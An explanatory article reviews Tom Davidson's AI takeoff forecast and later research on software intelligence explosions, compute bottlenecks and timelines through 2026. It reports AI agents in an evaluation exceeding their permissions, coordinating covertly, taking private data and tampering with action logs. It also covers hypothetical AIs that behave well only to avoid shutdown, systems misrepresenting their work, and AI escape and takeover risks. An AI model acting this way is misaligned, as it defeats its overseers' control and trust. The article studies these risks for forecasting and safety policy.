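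Docker and Davidson spent about five and a half minutes of the Future of Life Institute interview on market expectations about AI. Davidson later discussed them with the philosopher Will MacAskill in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They considered whether a philanthropist who expects transformative AI could grow an investment ten- to a hundredfold, since the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. This is consistent with Davidson's forecast, but it assumes that the market is wrong, whereas Halperin argues that market prices are a reason to doubt the forecast.

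### Why AGI by 2060 seemed hard to avoid

The episode's chapter title "Hard to avoid AGI by 2060" closely follows a heading in Davidson's January post. Davidson argues that AI can speed up its own development before it reaches human level. Avoiding AGI by 2060 would therefore require that nobody builds, before 2040, an AI good enough for AGI to follow within twenty years. That weaker system would be much easier to build than AGI, so Davidson raised his probability of AGI by 2060.

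The strength of this argument depends on how capable the AI of 2040 would have to be. If it could do most AI research, twenty years would probably be plenty of time for the rest. If it had automated a fifth of the economy the way machines automated farming, AGI might still be a long way off. Davidson's simulation put at least a tenth of the probability after 2100, so "hard to avoid" doesn't mean certain.

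People could also decide not to build AGI. Rodriguez raised the example of nuclear power, which stigma and regulation had held back despite its benefits. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that countries could do without nuclear power because they had other sources of energy, and that its costs had risen. He said the cost of AGI would fall. If it first cost a trillion dollars, it might later cost $100 billion and then $10 billion, until many countries and companies could afford it. AGI would also bring a large military advantage, and the United States had been quick to invest in nuclear weapons despite the danger. He thought governments could and should delay AGI, but that a permanent ban was very unrealistic.

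### The risks of a short takeoff

Davidson's main safety concern was how much time researchers would have to study AI that was similar to the dangerous kind but not yet as powerful. He told Future Matters that they could have years in a slow takeoff, but perhaps only months in a fast one, to observe deceptive systems in the laboratory, test ways to correct them and convince others that the problem was real. A fast takeoff would also leave researchers less time to use AI for safety research and governments less time to get involved, and a company with a small lead could end up with much more power than its rivals.

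Observation matters because a system can behave well for the wrong reason. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI trained to solve maths problems. It might come to care about people's wishes, or it might care only about correct answers and avoid causing obvious harm because its developers would otherwise shut it down. Both versions earn the same rewards, so the training doesn't distinguish between them. If the second version began by breaking into other computers for extra processing power, people might notice and correct it given several years, but they might not if it went from below human level to far above it in one year. Davidson meant this as an illustration and didn't think events were likely to unfold this way.

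The scenario that worried Davidson most began with an AI that made AI researchers about five times as productive, perhaps within ten to fifteen years. They could then do a year's work in about ten weeks, and he expected AI would soon be able to do everything the staff of OpenAI and DeepMind did at their computers. The chips used to train that AI could immediately run about a hundred million copies of it. If those systems sought power for their own purposes, he thought it would be too late to stop them. The weak step is the first one, because researchers who work five times as fast don't make progress five times as fast if they have to wait for the same experiments.

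In the same interview, Davidson estimated the chance of an AI takeover by 2070 at close to 20%. A year earlier, after spending a morning on the question, he had put it at slightly more than 10%. He raised the figure because he now thought sufficiently capable AI was more likely by 2070, and likely enough to arrive within twenty years that people would have less time to prepare. The estimate is his personal judgement, not an output of his takeoff model.

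Davidson's main proposal was that companies and governments agree in advance to slow down sharply once AI became potentially dangerous. He thought AI companies were counting on more time to use AI for safety research than they would get by default. He also favoured safety requirements strict enough to make AGI ten or even a hundred times as expensive to develop, though he admitted this was a lot to ask.

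Such an agreement needs a test for when to stop. The Future of Life Institute interview has a chapter of about a minute and a half on what to do if AI models fail safety evaluations. Drawing on Davidson's report, Alexander also called for companies to set clear criteria for halting, because progress would speed up just as it became most dangerous. The tests would also need a wide safety margin. If AI improved a thousandfold in a year, as Davidson thought possible after full automation of AI research, a system that passed in January could have a successor about thirty times better by July.

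The next chapter, two minutes long, is about cybersecurity at AI companies. A pause also depends on security, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that can be stolen. A thief can run the model without paying to train it, and can carry on after its developer has stopped.

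## How the forecast has fared, 2024 to December 2026

In the last half hour of the 2023 interview, Docker and Davidson discuss how AI could progress without more computing power. Three months later, Davidson, Denain and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which reviews one way this happens, "post-training enhancements". These techniques improve a model after its main training run. For example, a developer can teach the model to use a web browser, have it generate a hundred answers and submit the best one, or organise copies of it into an agent that divides up a task.

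The inventors of these techniques had tested them on different benchmarks, so the paper converted the results into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C and given a technique scores as well as a model trained with compute C′ without it, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small language model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20. Teaching it to use the tools added about 0.1% to its training compute.

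Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Many techniques didn't make the model more expensive to use, but a few made each answer at least a hundred times as expensive.

On Davidson's scale, where AGI takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20%-AI, a fivefold gain is 0.7 orders of magnitude. A few such gains can't simply be added up to close the gap, because many of them apply only to particular tasks. Training a model to follow instructions raised effective compute more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions, but not at all on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other people's published results and couldn't say how much the techniques would achieve together. The paper does show that AI can improve between large training runs, which matters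 for how fast it could improve itself.

### Returns to software research

Davidson took up that question in 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. As in Davidson's 2023 report, progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

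They illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

Which of these happens depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. Since the workforce has also doubled, the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few look like this:

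| r | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

When r is 3, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about 80 days. Progress can't keep accelerating forever, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of the chips. When r is 0.7, progress slows over time, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson estimate, very roughly, that this improvement is similar to a year of progress in leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including gains from better and more numerous chips.

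To estimate r, they compared how fast algorithms had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. The result was 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. They raised the estimate to between 1 and 4, partly because these measures leave out post-training enhancements, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because earlier researchers had a growing supply of chips. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if the supply of chips stayed fixed and people didn't intervene. In 2023 Davidson had said about 65%.

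Later estimates of r are also close to 1, where a small error changes the answer. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r at about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, but the range for computer vision extended well below 1. They argued that historical data were too weak to settle the matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that with such values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. A year's progress at the 2026 rate would then take five weeks. Davidson is a co-author, along with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

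### Chips for experiments

The main objection is one Davidson pointed out in 2023, that automating the researchers doesn't provide more chips for their experiments. Earlier software progress may have depended on a growing supply of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also rely on smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could catch bugs before a run started and stop it as soon as the result was clear, or concentrate on techniques such as better prompts, which need little compute to test.

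More efficient training algorithms let researchers run more experiments only if the useful experiments stay about the same size. If researchers use the efficiency gains to train larger leading models, and they learn little from much smaller ones, their experiments must grow too, and the number they can run stays the same.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu studied how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per researcher between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this time. If a company can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per researcher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. When σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute increases compute per researcher by 2%. If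 σ is above 1, extra AI labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips limits research, however many AIs work on it.

Whitfill and Wu's first model measures compute in ordinary units and gives a σ of 2.6, which supports Eth and Davidson. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. It gives a σ of about zero, which implies that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. Both results are uncertain, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. This especially weakens the second model, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say that only more data can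 settle the question.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a different model, in which AI has to take over research tasks one group at a time, as in Davidson's 2023 simulation. Tadepalli objects that using r assumes enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, as if some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. He therefore estimates separate returns for efficiency (how much work AI does per chip) and capability (the share of research tasks it can do). Both must be above 1, because improving efficiency alone leaves the research held up by the remaining human tasks, and improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

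His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both ranges include values below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The figure also doesn't account for the chips needed for experiments. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

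In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether AI was already speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Under their assumptions, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the feedback has been getting stronger. They add that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case AI research could accelerate while the economy did not. Davidson's takeoff ends only when AI can do all cognitive tasks, so this narrower acceleration wouldn't complete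 it.

A large training run can also take three months or more, and AI researchers can't use the better model until it's finished. Eth and Davidson suggest spending part of each gain in efficiency on shorter runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into 20 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, AI can still improve faster and faster, but it can't improve without limit by a particular date, as it does in the simplest models. That would require the time per round to shrink rapidly towards zero. Post-training enhancements would help, since they don't require a new run, though nobody knows how much they can improve a model.

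### Earlier dates from newer models

The inputs to Davidson's 2023 forecast are easier to check than its conclusion, and the most important one, the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs, was too low. *Takeoff speeds update*, another researcher's rerun of his model, compares this input with Epoch AI's later measurements. The original online version of the model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. It had actually been growing about 12-fold, because each year physical compute grew four- to fivefold and algorithms became three times as efficient. At 12-fold, training runs would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in less than four years without any help from AI, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple calculation. The researcher doesn't expect this growth to last much beyond 2030, when the data centres for a single company's next models would cost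 hundreds of billions of dollars.

The faster growth alone moves the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rerun also assumes that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implies that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. Together, the two changes give a central date around 2028 and an average across scenarios of 2030. The faster growth is based on measurements, but the author admits that the second change is a guess and hard to ground in data. Davidson offered suggestions on the rerun, but its dates are not his revision of the 2043 median.

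Epoch AI built a successor to Davidson's model, described in *GATE* (2025). Davidson had set the growth of investment by hand. In GATE, an imaginary planner decides each year how much the world should consume and how much it should invest in chips, research and other capital, so investment rises when AI is expected to yield a good return. The model includes the extra cost of building chip factories quickly, and users can make investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do. Real companies may invest less than this planner would, because rivals benefit from their research. GATE also leaves out shortages of data. With its median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

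The AI Futures Project's model covers a later stretch of AI progress than Davidson's. Its takeoff starts when AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company and ends with superintelligence, well beyond Davidson's endpoint. Between the two, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, because faster coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that this takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

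Not all newer models give earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's median for full automation of coding is three to five years later than in its previous model, mostly because the project now expects less help from AI before that point. In a 2023 survey that the project cites, academic AI researchers' median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the survey defined it.

### What AI could already automate

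The clearest measurements concern AI research and software. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". In METR's January 2026 data, which Tadepalli uses, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 AI could do only research tasks that take experts seconds, and that it can now do ones that take hours to days. If the trend continues, they expect it to handle projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think full automation of AI research by then is a possibility worth taking seriously.

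The percentage in Davidson's definition depends on the mix of short and long tasks in the work, as well as on the horizon. Tadepalli estimated that mix from the lengths of METR's test tasks and concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research. The real mix could be quite different, since METR picked the tasks for testing. He notes that nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research, let alone a record of which ones AI can do.

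Anthropic has come closest to producing one. It divided its own research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is one company's assessment of itself, and the rise may be so steep partly because many tasks met the threshold for "high-level supervision" at about the same time. If the result does mean that AI could readily automate a fifth of AI research by mid-2026, Davidson's 2023 forecast would put full automation of that research around 2031. His median for going from a fifth to full automation was five years for AI research, compared with three for the whole economy.

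The economic figures are far smaller. Davidson values each 1% of cognitive tasks at about $0.5 trillion a year. The AI Futures Project put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, which corresponds to 0.04% of tasks. Revenue was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion, Davidson's figure for 20%-AI, in 2030, and $50 trillion, the value of all cognitive work, a little over a year later. The forecasters themselves find it somewhat silly to extend the trend this far, since every earlier technology boom levelled off.

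Revenue is also a poor guide to what AI could readily automate, since it measures only what customers have already bought. A bank might be able to automate a tenth of its work but wait five years because of regulation, old computer systems or staff who object. Benchmark scores are likely to overstate what AI could automate. Chan and colleagues cite cases where AI does well on a test but doesn't make real projects more productive, and say that current systems still cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misrepresent their work.

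The true share therefore lies between what people use AI for and what it can do in tests, and the two were very far apart in 2026. The 2.5% in *Takeoff speeds update* and Anthropic's 26% both refer to AI research, which is probably easier to automate than most jobs. Neither figure shows whether AI has reached 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy, which is when Davidson's three years begin.

### Failed tests and company security

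Docker and Davidson also discussed what should happen if a model fails its safety tests. But even a model that passes can become more dangerous later if someone finds a cheap way to enhance it, according to the 2023 retraining paper. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which a company takes protective measures well before a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

Eth and Davidson proposed a similar limit on speed. Companies would commit not to build systems that push software progress beyond, say, five times its recent pace unless they had strong security, ways to monitor the AIs doing the research, and a requirement for outside approval of major decisions. Such a commitment has to cover unreleased models, since companies use their best systems internally first. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either don't cover this internal research adequately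 or don't say what companies must report. They want governments to consider requiring outside evaluations before companies use new systems internally, and to prepare ways of pausing particular research projects in data centres.

The tests themselves can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but according to Chan and colleagues, they set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, obtained private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

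In 2023 the usual worry about security at AI companies was that an outsider would steal a model's weights. The Hugging Face incident shows that a company also has to contain its own systems. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on networks isolated from the outside, which would make it harder for thieves to copy the weights and for an AI to escape. Isolation would become a bigger drawback as AI did more of the research, because an isolated system can't use the tools and data on the internet.
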